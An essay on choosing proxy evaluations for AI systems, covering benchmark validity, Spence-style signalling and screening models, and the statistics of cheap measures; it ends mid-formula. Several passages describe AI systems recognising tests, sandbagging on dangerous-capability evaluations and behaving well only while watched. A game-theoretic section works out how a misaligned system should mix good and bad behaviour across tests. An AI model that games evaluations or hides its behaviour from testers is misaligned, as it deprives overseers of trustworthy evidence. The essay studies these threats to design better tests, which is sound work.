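# Choosing proxy evaluations for AI capabilities and trustworthiness

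## Why AI systems are judged by indirect measures

A proxy evaluation judges an AI system by something easy to observe that is expected to correlate with something slow, expensive, dangerous or impossible to observe. Nearly all testing of AI systems works this way, because nobody can try a system on every input it will receive or in every place people will use it. For this reason, *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats test sets as stand-ins for performance in the world. A good stand-in saves a great deal of money, but it is hard to tell from the score alone whether a stand-in is good or misleading.

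### Target, proxy and direct measurement

Suppose a firm wants an AI agent to run its customer support, and ten vendors offer one. An agent is a system that takes many steps with tools (searching files, sending emails, changing records in a database) to finish a task. The firm wants its customers to renew their contracts, but renewals come due only after about six months. Today it has a one-hour test in which each agent works through a batch of old support tickets.

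The *target* is the property one wants to know, which here is how well each agent would do this job. The *proxy* is an easier measure used in its place, here the score on the one-hour test. *Direct measurement* means observing the target itself, or the closest feasible thing to it. For example, the firm could give each agent a tenth of its customers for six months and count the renewals. Even this would only approximate the target, because the trial would cover this half-year's customers, while the firm's choice will also affect next year's.

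The firm needs only to pick a good agent, so a proxy that puts the ten agents in roughly the right order is enough, even if its scores don't show how many customers each would keep. If the firm were instead deciding whether any agent is good enough to replace its staff, the right order would not help, because all ten might be bad.

Employers have had this problem for much longer. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) begins its economic model of education with an employer who cannot observe an applicant's productivity before hiring, and often not for some time afterwards, because the job takes time to learn. The employer therefore looks at visible attributes, such as a degree, and uses experience with earlier hires to judge how the degree relates to output. The firm with ten agents has the advantage that it can give all ten the same test on the same afternoon. But it has less experience to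 draw on than employers, who have decades of graduates to learn from, because vendors replace their agents so often that last year's record is partly a record of other products.

### What makes direct measurement costly

The most obvious obstacle to measuring AI systems directly is money and time. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) notes that one evaluation of an agent can cost thousands of dollars and take days. It estimates that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one item of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix, costs about $1.19. An item of GPQA, a multiple-choice science quiz, costs about $0.009, less than a hundredth as much. Even SWE-bench Verified is a cheap substitute for watching an agent work on a software project for months.

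Even an evaluator with plenty of money may have to wait for the outcome it wants to measure. The support firm, for example, cannot get its renewal figures early. Similarly, a pupil who solves more exercises with an AI tutor may or may not have learnt more algebra, and finding out takes a later exam without the tutor. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "temporal collapse" for the mistake of treating short-term or AI-assisted performance as lasting ability.

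Some capabilities are too dangerous to test directly, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators instead set harmless proxy tasks that call for similar skills, and if the model fails them, they infer that it could not manage the dangerous task either. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Declare and Justify* that this inference requires success at the harmless task to be necessary for success at the dangerous one. If there is another route to the weapon that the evaluators did not think of, failing the proxy task is only weak evidence that the model cannot help make one.

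Rare failures are hard to measure directly because it takes so many tests to observe one. Suppose an agent wipes a customer's records once in 10,000 tickets. A test of 100 tickets has a 99% chance of showing no failures, and the firm would have to run about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, lists predicting worst-case risks among the persistent weaknesses of current benchmarks and audits.

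Finally, a system may behave differently when someone is watching. An agent might follow the rules on customer data whenever its inputs look like a test, and ignore them later. The same research agenda reports that some models have begun to show signs of evaluation awareness, which means recognizing that they are probably being tested. Making a test longer does not help much if it still looks like a test. The firm can overcome expense and delay with enough money and patience, and can sometimes overcome rarity, but spending more does not make a weapon safe to build.

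### Reliability and validity

The most common proxy for an AI system is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. The rule may be an answer key, a program that checks the result, or a *model judge*, which is a language model that grades another system's output in place of a human. The support firm might use a model judge to grade a thousand replies to customers.

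A score is *reliable* if it comes out the same when the measurement is repeated, with a second run of the same agent or a second judge. It is *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) makes this distinction between repeatability and closeness to the system's actual behaviour in the world. A valid score must be somewhat reliable, because pure noise correlates with nothing, but a reliable score can still be invalid. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study of ten agent benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. That agent should pass 38% again if it is rerun on the same tasks, so its score is highly repeatable but is no evidence of skill at booking flights.

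Agreement between judges can mislead in the same way. If a benchmark's simulated customers write more politely and ask more questions than real ones, three judges may agree perfectly about conversations that no real customer would have had.

*Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts the target, usually given as a correlation. A correlation, written ρ, is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures move together across a particular set of things. For the support firm, that set is the ten agents, and the correlation compares their ranking on the test with their ranking by renewals six months later. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that public rankings of agents should rest on this sort of comparison between rank on the test and rank outside it. According to the paper, the weakest version is to split one benchmark in two and check that both halves rank the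 systems alike. Only a failure on this check is informative, and it counts heavily against the benchmark.

The firm needs the correlation now, but the renewal figures won't arrive for six months. It has to estimate the correlation from a *calibration set*, the systems or cases for which both the proxy and the target are already available. If the firm ran six agents last year and kept their test scores and renewal figures, those six agents are its calibration set. Six is a very small sample, and the correlation may not hold for a new agent built differently.

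The firm should also check whether published scores already rank the ten agents about as well as the one-hour test does. If they do, the firm gains nothing by running the test. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) uses the term "incremental validity" for whether a score adds information beyond general indicators of capability.

A test has *construct validity* if its score reflects the quality it is named after. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) distinguishes criteria, which can be measured directly, from constructs, which cannot. Testing a model on arithmetic settles whether it can serve as a calculator, which is a claim about a criterion, but gives little evidence about whether it is intelligent, which is a claim about a construct.

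A benchmark can measure something quite different from what its name suggests. In one item from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models and found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Someone who buys a model because its BBQ score suggests low bias may therefore be getting better reasoning instead.

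A proxy can have predictive validity without anyone knowing why. Suppose that last year's agents that wrote longer replies kept more customers. The firm could choose agents by reply length and do quite well, until a vendor releases one that writes long replies but lacks whatever kept those customers. Evidence that a test requires the same skills as the job gives some reason to expect that test scores will keep predicting job performance.

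Whether a test has these properties depends on how its scores are interpreted and used. Shepard (2016) quotes the joint *Standards* of the American educational and psychological testing associations, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. The one-hour test might be valid for choosing among the ten agents but not for deciding whether the winner may issue refunds unsupervised.

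*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that only about half of the articles discussed whether their benchmark was valid. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), 16% of the articles in that review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so it is unclear whether many of the published differences are reliable.

### Capability and trustworthiness

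*Capability* is what a system can do when it tries. *Trustworthiness* is how reliably it behaves as intended, including when nobody observes it. The support firm needs both, because an agent that can resolve tickets may still sometimes invent a refund policy to get one closed.

An hour of testing gives much better evidence of an agent's capability than of its trustworthiness. Solving a hard ticket shows that the agent can solve such tickets, provided its maker did not train it on the answers. But even an untrustworthy agent can behave well for an hour while it is being tested.

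Incentives also make safety harder to measure than skill. A system usually has no reason to hide a skill that its user wants. Its maker has a reason to exaggerate the skill, but customers will often find out when they use the system. Looking safe helps the maker win sales and permission to release the system, whether or not it is safe. The system itself may look safer than it is without having a human-like motive, because training that rewards good behaviour only where graders can see it may produce good behaviour only there. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) warns that evaluations may therefore capture how a model presents itself and miss how it will act in deployment.

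Capability tests for skills that trigger restrictions are an exception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers' if-then commitments to add security measures, deployment controls and monitoring if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. Under such a rule, a low score avoids the added restrictions. Barnett and Thiergart therefore count strategic underperformance, where a model does worse on a test than it could, among the threats to tests of dangerous capability. A high score on these tests is still good evidence, but a low score warrants as much suspicion as a clean record on a trustworthiness test.

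Public benchmarks also cover trustworthiness thinly. Caban cites a mapping of 194,955 benchmark questions onto the capabilities named in the European Union's AI Act. Hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage, while evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development accounted for none. This is a failure of *content validity*, the extent to which the tasks cover the whole domain, and more precise results on the other questions would not correct it.

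### Chains of proxies

A proxy often stands in for another proxy. For example, evaluators may use a quiz to predict scores on an agent benchmark, and use those scores to predict performance on real work. Evidence that one of these predictions is accurate is not evidence that the other is.

Results on quiz questions can be strongly linked to scores on agent benchmarks. Song and colleagues picked a small set of items from 19 cheap benchmarks and fitted a formula that predicts a model's agent-benchmark score from its results on those items. They tested this on 14 models, predicting each model's score with a formula fitted to the other 13. Predicted and actual scores on four agent benchmarks correlated at above 0.80, and the method put about 85% of pairs of models in the right order, for less than 1% of the cost. The result is encouraging for predicting agent-benchmark scores, though 14 models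 is a small sample.

The link between agent benchmarks and real work looks weaker, at least if the scores are taken at face value. In SWE-bench Verified, a fix counts as correct if it passes automated tests. METR (2026), in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so maintainer review, though more direct, is also noisy. After adjusting for that noise, METR found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. The agents had a single attempt with no feedback, and the newest model in the sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure may not hold for later systems or better prompting.

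Benchmark scores can be inaccurate in level and still rank models correctly, and METR does not claim that the benchmark is useless for comparing models. But there is a hint that the ranking may be unreliable too. GPT-5 had 61 passing fixes in the review, nearly the same as Claude Opus 4 with 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 63, yet METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models.

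It is tempting to multiply along the chain. Caban does so for three stages of agent testing: if they lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, less than 42% remains. He presents this as a heuristic and not as a theorem, and for correlations the caution is well placed. Suppose that, across some set of agents, the quiz $Q$ correlates at 0.8 with the benchmark $B$, and the benchmark at 0.6 with results at work $W$. The correlation between quiz and work must then lie within

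$$\rho_{QB}\,\rho_{BW} \pm \sqrt{(1-\rho_{QB}^2)(1-\rho_{BW}^2)} = 0.48 \pm 0.48,$$

that is, anywhere from 0 to 0.96. It equals the product, 0.48, only if the quiz has no further relation to work once one holds the benchmark score fixed. The bottom of the range is a real possibility. Quiz and benchmark may agree because both reward an agent for satisfying an automated grader, which no customer cares about.

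The support firm may well encounter such a chain if a vendor offers a quiz score that correlates highly with a well-known agent benchmark. Before relying on the score, the firm would also need evidence of how the benchmark relates to support work. Quiz scores and renewal figures for the same past agents would be better still, because the firm could use them to test the whole chain at once.

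## Signals and screening tests in economic theory

A vendor chooses whether to show the support firm a quiz score. It may have prepared its agent for that quiz, and it could have withheld a poor result. Economists have studied this situation since the 1970s, mostly for job applicants. They define a *signal* as an observable act that the judged party chooses and that informs others about a hidden quality. Every applicant would like to look good, so a signal stays informative only if something, which in most of these models is cost, stops the bad ones from sending it.

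### Spence's model of schooling

In Spence's model, less able workers each produce 1 for the employer and able workers each produce 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart when hiring. Schooling adds nothing to what either kind produces, but $y$ units of it cost a less able worker $y$ and an able worker only $y/2$, counting time and effort as well as money.

Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least $y^*$ units of schooling is able. They pay 2 to those workers and 1 to everyone else. Nobody gains by stopping short of $y^*$ or going beyond it, so each worker gets either $y^*$ units or none. A less able worker stays out of school if

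$$1 > 2 - y^*, \quad\text{that is,}\quad y^* > 1,$$

and an able worker goes to school if

$$2 - \frac{y^*}{2} > 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad y^* < 2.$$

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two types perfectly. At 1.5, for example, meeting the requirement costs an able worker 0.75 and a less able worker 1.5, and would raise either one's wage by 1. Employers then find that their schooled workers produce 2 and the others produce 1, as they expected, so they have no reason to change the wages they offer. This is an equilibrium in Spence's sense. There are infinitely many of them, and the model doesn't determine whether the requirement will be, say, 1.1 or 1.9.

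### An accurate signal can be wasteful

If there were no schooling, employers would have to pay everyone the same. With a share $q_1$ of less able workers, the average worker produces $2 - q_1$, and that would be the wage. An able worker is better off with the signal only if

$$2 - \frac{y^*}{2} > 2 - q_1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad y^* < 2q_1.$$

Since $y^*$ must be above 1, this is possible only if $q_1$ is above one half. When able workers make up more than half of the workforce, the system leaves even them worse off, however low the requirement is.

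For example, suppose 70% of workers are able. Without schooling, everyone earns 1.7. With a requirement just above 1, able workers earn 2, spend about 0.5 on school and keep about 1.5, while the less able earn 1. Everyone is worse off, although employers identify every worker correctly. An able worker can't avoid this loss by skipping school, because employers would then pay her 1. If only 20% were able, everyone would earn 1.2 without schooling, and able workers would gain from any requirement below 1.6. The less able would still lose, because their wage would fall from 1.2 to 1.

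Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 costs each able worker another 0.4 without improving the sorting. A perfectly accurate signal can therefore cost more than it is worth.

Spence accepts the objection that sorting has a value of its own because it puts people in the right jobs, and says that whether the system is efficient depends on the realistic alternatives to it. In his example, knowing who is able only changes what each person is paid. But the support firm would get better service by identifying a better agent, so even an expensive test might be worth its cost.

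### When passing costs everyone the same

If schooling instead costs each type $y$, both types compare the same raise with the same cost. They therefore make the same choice, so an employer cannot tell them apart by their schooling.

The requirement may survive anyway. If 70% of workers are able, and employers pay 1.7 to anyone with $y^*$ units and 1 to anyone without, both types gain 0.7 by meeting the requirement and will do so as long as it costs them less than that. Employers get the average output they expected and never see an able worker without schooling, so they have no reason to change what they pay. By analogy, a benchmark that every vendor passes could remain a condition of sale for years because no vendor will risk leaving it out.

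A difference in cost is necessary for a signal to work, but it isn't sufficient. Spence gives the example of schooling that is available only in amounts of one or three units. Three units cost an able worker 1.5, which is more than the raise, and one unit doesn't cost less able workers enough to keep them out. A test for AI agents can fail in the same way if it has only an easy version that any vendor can pass and a hard version that no vendor finds worth attempting.

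Spence distinguishes signals from *indices*, which are observable attributes that a person cannot alter, such as age. A past record is also an index, because nobody can change it afterwards. Indices cannot be gamed, but they can lead to arbitrary differences in treatment. Spence imagines men and women with the same mix of abilities and the same costs of schooling. Employers could believe that 1.1 units of schooling show ability in a man but that a woman needs 1.9, and their experience with each group would confirm both beliefs. Similarly, buyers of AI agents might demand far more testing from a start-up than from a famous laboratory with an equally good product, and never learn that the extra testing was unnecessary.

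### Signalling and screening

With signalling, the party that has the information moves first, as when workers get schooling and employers respond to it. With *screening*, the party that wants the information sets the test. Joseph Stiglitz's 1975 article on screening and education is the classic treatment. A vendor's published benchmark score is a signal, and the support firm's own one-hour test is a screening test.

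Screening gives the firm more control because it can test agents on tickets that no vendor has seen, which makes memorized answers useless. But passing must still be harder for a bad agent than for a good one. If the tickets leak, a weak vendor can train on them at the same cost as a strong one, and passing no longer distinguishes the two.

### Scores that mix quality with skill at gaming

Spence's workers differ only in ability. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) let people differ in both their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their gaming ability, which determines how easily they can raise the observed action. The observer sees a single number, and either trait can make it high. Frankel and Kartik find that as the stakes rise, the number becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action.

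The mechanism is easiest to see in the leading example that Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, a set of slides, use to present the model. A candidate with natural level $\eta$ and gaming ability $\gamma$ chooses a score $x$ to maximize

$$s\,\hat\eta(x) - \frac{(x-\eta)^2}{\gamma},$$

where $\hat\eta(x)$ is the observer's estimate of $\eta$ and $s$ is the size of the stakes. If each extra point of score raises the estimate by $\beta$, the best choice is

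$$x = \eta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,s\beta\gamma.$$

Everyone inflates their score, and people who are better at gaming the test inflate theirs more. If everyone inflated by the same amount, the observer could subtract it. The score becomes less informative because people differ in gaming ability, which the observer cannot see.

Suppose that $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are unrelated, that each has a variance of 1, and that the observer reads scores off the best-fitting straight line. The slope of that line must then satisfy

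$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + (s\beta/2)^2},$$

and the correlation across candidates between score and natural level is $\sqrt{\beta}$. With no stakes, the correlation is 1. At $s = 4$ the slope is 0.5 and the correlation 0.71, and at $s = 20$ they are 0.2 and 0.45. The observer trusts each point less as the stakes rise, which discourages gaming somewhat, but the score still gets worse.

Frankel and Kartik also find that letting more observers see people's actions can make those actions less informative to the original observers. The same could plausibly happen in AI if a popular leaderboard adopted an obscure benchmark that had served a few careful buyers well. Vendors would then have a reason to prepare for the benchmark, and those buyers would lose a good proxy.

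An observer who can commit to a rule in advance has a partial remedy. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) illustrates the problem with a search engine that must estimate a website's relevance from pages that their owners may have tuned to rank highly. The designer commits to a rule for turning observed scores into estimates, chosen to make the estimates as close as possible to the natural level. In the numerical example above with $s = 4$, an observer who promises to count each point as only 0.42 reduces the average squared error from 0.50 to 0.46, because candidates game less. The promise is hard to keep because, once the less inflated scores are in, the observer would make better estimates by breaking it and counting each point as about 0.59.

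Making a score harder to game can backfire. Gans and Kominers, in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find that the effect depends on what the score decides. If it sets a price, such as a wage, then partly cleaning up a metric dominated by gaming can increase gaming, because buyers rely more on the cleaner metric and so pay more for each point. If the score only ranks candidates for a fixed number of places, cleaning it up never backfires. The support firm is closer to the ranking case because it is choosing one agent out of ten, whereas a firm that paid its vendor by the point would be in the pricing case.

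However, high stakes can make scores more informative. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, studied a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same standardized test either as a low-stakes school accountability exam or as a high-stakes admission exam for the country's top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the high-stakes exam, which is consistent with wealthy students preparing for it, but the higher stakes made the scores more informative about how students later did at university.

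Perhaps students don't try hard on an exam that doesn't matter to them, so low-stakes scores are also noisy. Or perhaps whatever helps students prepare for an exam also helps them at university. If the first explanation is right, an AI benchmark that no vendor has prepared for might similarly be noisy, partly measuring which agents happened to suit its format.

### When the measured task crowds out the rest

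In the model of muddled information, gaming makes the score less informative but doesn't change the underlying quality. Rewards can also lower the quality itself. In Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 model of multitask incentives, a worker divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Effort on one task makes effort on the others harder, so a larger bonus for a measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect whatever the test leaves out. If the unmeasured work is important enough, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even if it can measure the other work perfectly. This conclusion assumes that workers will do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay.

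Suppose a vendor has ten engineers working on a support agent. Some make it close tickets faster, which the support firm using it measures, and the rest stop it from inventing refund policies, which the firm doesn't measure. Say the agent's value to the firm is the square root of the product of the numbers of engineers on the two tasks. With five engineers on each, the value is 5. If the firm pays for speed and the vendor responds by putting nine engineers on speed and one on refund policies, the value falls to 3. A firm that looked only at its speed test would think the agent had improved.

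Keeping the scoring rule vague may help. Ederer, Holden and Meyer, in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, study a worker with two tasks who privately knows which one is easier for him. If he doesn't know how much each task will count, he balances his effort more than he would under a transparent contract. The support firm could apply this by telling vendors that it will score both speed and honesty, but not how much each will count. Opacity would not help if the firm had no way to measure honesty.

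### Candidates who hide how much they prepared

An evaluator might try to correct a score for preparation by asking candidates how much they prepared. Vravosinos (2025), in *Multidimensional screening of strategic candidates*, shows when this works. In his model, a candidate has some amount of training and talent. She can prove any part of her training, but she cannot prove that she isn't hiding more, and she cannot prove her talent. The evaluator can pay a fee to verify a score that rises with both training and talent. The candidate only wants to be accepted, and the evaluator commits to a rule in advance.

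Suppose the score is the average of training and talent, each measured from 0 to 1, and the evaluator cares only about talent. Ann has training of 0.8 and talent of 0.4. Beth has training of 0.4 and talent of 0.8. Both score 0.6. An evaluator who knew their training could work out their talent, but Ann can look the same as Beth by showing only half of the evidence of her training. Any rule that accepts Beth must therefore accept Ann.

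Vravosinos calls a score like this *training-biased* because it gives training more weight relative to talent than the evaluator does. The best rule then never judges a candidate on both evidence and a verified score. It offers up to two routes: a candidate can prove enough training to be accepted without a test, or she can show no evidence and reach a fixed score. When verification is free, the evaluator doesn't need the first route. Either way, the rule accepts some trained but untalented candidates and rejects some talented but untrained ones, even if the evaluator places no value on training. An expensive test makes this worse, because the evaluator saves money by accepting more people on their training alone.

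If the score is *talent-biased*, meaning that it gives talent more weight than the evaluator does, candidates have no reason to hide their training. The evaluator can then both ask for evidence and verify the score. If verification is free, the evaluator makes no mistakes.

Vravosinos writes about people, but by analogy one can treat an AI agent's training as practice on material that resembles the test, and its talent as skill on tasks that do not. The analogy suggests that the support firm should not expect vendors to volunteer how much their agents practised if the firm will mark them down for it. Vravosinos also considers an evaluator who sees all of a candidate's training and can therefore work out her talent from the score. An independent audit of an agent's training data would bring the firm closer to that position than a statement from the vendor would.

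### Testing a system that cannot tell a test from real use

In all of these models the candidate is a person or a firm. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, make the AI system the strategic party. The system is either aligned or misaligned, and the evaluator doesn't know which. The system chooses between a good action and a bad one. In real use, the evaluator gains $G$ from the good action and loses 1 from the bad one. A misaligned system gains $R$ from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. If the evaluator never deploys the system, both get 0. The system's actions in a test affect its payoff only by influencing whether the evaluator deploys it.

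If a misaligned system can tell when it is being tested, it behaves well during the test and takes the bad action once deployed. An aligned system also passes, and since passing is equally hard for both types, the test is worthless as a signal in Spence's sense.

Now suppose that the evaluator runs $N$ tests, resets the system's memory after each one, and makes the tests look exactly like real use. The system knows the rules but not whether it is in a test. It therefore has to take the good action with the same probability $p$ every time. If the evaluator deploys it only after $N$ good results, a misaligned system expects

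$$p^N\big[(1-p)R - p\big].$$

With $p = 0$ the evaluator never deploys it. With $p = 1$ the evaluator always deploys it, but it then does only what it dislikes. Its best choice lies in between:

$$p = \frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}.$$

Take $R = 9$, so that a misaligned system gains a lot from misbehaving. With one test, it behaves well, and so passes, 45% of the time. With ten tests, it behaves well 82% of the time in each, but its chance of passing all ten is only 13%. With fifty tests, the chance is about 0.2%. Adding tests makes the system more likely to behave well in each one, but also gives it more opportunities to misbehave, and Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect is always larger.

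If $R$ is greater than $1/G$, the evaluator can do better than rejecting every misaligned system by deploying those that behave well often enough. It promises to deploy any system whose share of good results is above a threshold, and with many tests it can raise a misaligned system's rate of good behaviour close to $R/(R+1)$, or 90% in the example. This works only if the evaluator can bind itself to the rule. Otherwise, it would want to deploy such a well-behaved system whatever the test results, so the system would have no reason to behave well. The evaluator could then do no better than it would by deploying only aligned systems.

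Chen and colleagues relax the strong assumption that tests are perfectly disguised. The system may receive clues about whether it is in a test, as long as every clue it could see in real use also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. With enough tests, the evaluator can still screen out misaligned systems almost perfectly. Deployment would leave a misaligned system worse off unless it misbehaved after at least one of these clues, and that clue will keep appearing in tests.

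The number of tests needed can be very large, though. With $R = 9$, there must be some clue after which the system misbehaves at least 10% of the time. If that clue appears in one test in 1,000 and the system behaves perfectly otherwise, it may misbehave in only one test in 10,000. Catching it would then take about 30,000 tests, as with the support agent that rarely wipes a customer's records. If some clue appears only in real use, such as a bank confirming that money has moved, the guarantee no longer holds.

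Resetting the system's memory is important. Suppose instead that the system remembers earlier rounds but doesn't know how many tests there will be, because the evaluator draws the number at random. In the limit, this works as well as resetting the memory if the evaluator is bound to follow the draw. Without that commitment, the tests are useless. There will be some round at which a misaligned system is sure to misbehave, and an evaluator with serious doubts about the system would refuse to deploy it at that round, even if the draw had selected that round for deployment.

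Chen and colleagues say a task must meet three conditions. The evaluator must be able to simulate it well, be able to judge the result in testing, and face no real risk until deployment. Writing a mathematical proof may qualify. They are less confident about valuable work that takes long planning, which is harder to simulate and grade. They also leave out retraining. A misaligned system that expects a similar system to replace it has less to lose by failing.

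### What carries over to AI

Only Chen and colleagues write about AI systems, so applying the other models to AI requires inference. The table gives one way to apply them, listing what a good system and a bad one would each have to do or give up to pass.

| Test | Who acts strategically | Cost of passing with a good system | Cost of passing with a bad system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with public answers | The developer | Low | Low: train on the answers |
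| Private test on new tasks | The developer | Little beyond normal development | High: build the missing skill |
| Behaviour test that the system recognizes | The system | None | None: behave well until it ends |
| Behaviour test that looks like real use | The system | None | A possible chance to do what it wants |

On this reading, the first and third tests fail for the same reason that schooling fails as a signal when it is equally hard for everyone. To repair them, an evaluator needs to use fresh questions in the benchmark and keep the system from recognizing the behaviour test.

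The analogy fails in several places. Workers in Spence's model face their own costs of schooling and choose how much schooling to get accordingly. A developer may not know whether its system is trustworthy, so it can send a false signal in good faith, and punishing dishonest developers would not prevent that. The system itself earns no wage and pays no fees, and passing a behaviour test burdens it only if good behaviour conflicts with its aims.

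The formula for $p$ also does not apply to a system that behaves well in tests only because of its training, without weighing consequences. Tests that look like real use should still expose such a system, probably more easily than one that does weigh them, since it has no reason to behave better when the evaluator runs more of these tests.

Schooling in Spence's example sorts workers without making them more productive, whereas work on a benchmark may make an AI system more useful. Spence says his conclusions do not depend on schooling being unproductive. But if schooling becomes productive enough relative to its cost, everyone gets it and it may stop being a signal. Similarly, a benchmark that drives real progress might improve every system until their scores no longer distinguish them.

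Job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, and Spence warns that markets with frequent sellers are likely to work differently. A few large AI developers sell to the same customers year after year, so they could lose future sales by publishing a misleading score. That risk should discourage misleading claims about capability more than misleading claims about trustworthiness, which are harder for customers to check.

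Unlike employers, evaluators of AI can also copy a candidate, reset its memory and give it the same test a thousand times. Chen and colleagues' scheme requires this, though they add that it might be unethical if AI systems have welfare.

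## When a cheap measure saves money

A cheap measure may not save money, even when nobody games it. That depends on the decision the evaluator faces, how closely the measure correlates with the target, and how much cheaper it is than measuring the target directly.

### Picking the best of ten

Suppose that the support firm's one-hour test correlates at ρ with renewals across agents, and that both measures follow a bell curve. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a draw from the mean). The agent with the top test score will therefore be about 1.54 standard deviations above average on the test. Its expected advantage on the target is smaller by the factor ρ:

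$$\text{expected gain} = \rho \times 1.54 \text{ standard deviations}.$$

With ρ = 0.5, the gain is 0.77 standard deviations. Choosing at random would gain nothing on average, and knowing each agent's true quality would gain 1.54, so this test captures half of the possible gain. It does so even though it often gets individual comparisons wrong. Under the same assumptions, a proxy puts two random agents in the right order with probability

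$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi},$$

which is two thirds at ρ = 0.5. The 85% of pairs that Song and colleagues' PACE ordered correctly would correspond to a ρ of about 0.89.

The winner's test score overstates how good the agent is. Suppose that agents resolve 60% of tickets on average, both in the test and at work, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each. The top scorer among ten agents will score about 75% on the test but resolve only about 68% of tickets at work. A score reflects quality and other things, such as a lucky batch of tickets, and the top scorer has usually benefited from both. This happens even if the test is accurate for the average agent. The firm can correct for it by multiplying the score's distance from the average by ρ, which is 0.5 here. The corrected score is 60 + 0.5 × (75 − 60), or about 68%.

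As the firm tests more agents, the gain grows slowly and the test overstates the winner's performance by more. The top scorer among 100 agents would score about 85% on the test and resolve about 73% of tickets at work. The firm would have to test nearly 600 agents to gain as much as it would from knowing exactly how well each of ten agents performs at work.

### What a better measure is worth

The *value of information* is how much better the expected outcome is with a measurement than without it. If one standard deviation of agent quality is worth $200,000 in renewals, choosing by the one-hour test is worth 0.77 × $200,000, or about $154,000. Suppose, for simplicity, that a six-month trial reveals an agent's quality exactly. Trials of all ten agents would then be worth about $308,000, so the firm should prefer them to the test only if their extra cost, including the cost of the half-year's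 delay, is less than $154,000.

The firm can do better by using the test to pick the top three agents and then trying out only those. Its expected gain is then about 1.3 standard deviations, or $260,000. Trying out the other seven as well would add only about $50,000 to that. A weak proxy is often more useful for making a shortlist than for making the final choice.

A measurement that cannot change the decision has no value of this kind, however accurate it is. If the firm has already signed with one vendor and cannot leave, ranking the other nine doesn't help it.

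These calculations also require a value for ρ, and a small calibration set gives only a rough estimate. If the firm finds a correlation of 0.5 among last year's six agents, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.9, so the test might capture most of the possible gain or be worse than choosing at random.

### Estimating how good one system is

After choosing an agent, the firm may want to know what share of the agent's replies are correct. It can pay people to grade a random sample and have a model judge grade many more replies for much less money. ρ is now the correlation between human and judge grades across that one agent's replies. A judge that ranks agents well may still be poor at telling one agent's correct replies from its incorrect ones.

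If people grade $n$ random replies, the variance of the average grade is $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single grade. Now suppose the judge grades the same replies and a practically unlimited number of others. If it passes 90% of the $n$ replies but only 85% of all replies, the sample was probably easier than usual, and the firm should lower its estimate. The best straight-line adjustment removes a share $\rho^2$ of the variance and leaves

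$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}{n}.$$

Without the judge, the firm would need $n/(1-\rho^2)$ human grades to get the same variance. This number is the *effective sample size*. For 300 human grades, it is 400 at ρ = 0.5 and about 1,580 at ρ = 0.9.

Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review of AI measurement in economics, give a version for a limited pool. If the pool holds $N$ replies and people grade $n$ of them, the effective sample size is

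$$\frac{nN}{n + (N-n)(1-\rho^2)}.$$

With 200 human grades, a pool of 2,000 replies and a correlation of ρ = 0.7 between the cheap measure and the human grades, the effective sample size is 358, compared with 392 for an unlimited pool. Dell and Rambachan say that for a yes-or-no question, a couple of hundred careful human labels are often enough if the model's predictions are reasonably accurate.

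### When the mixture beats direct measurement

The judge's grades cost money too, and the firm could have spent it on more human grades. Statisticians use the name *double sampling* for taking a cheap measurement on a large sample and an expensive one on part of it. Suppose the judge grades $N$ replies at a cost of $c_J$ each, and people grade $n$ of those at $c_H$ each. For large samples, the variance of the adjusted estimate is

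$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{N}\right),$$

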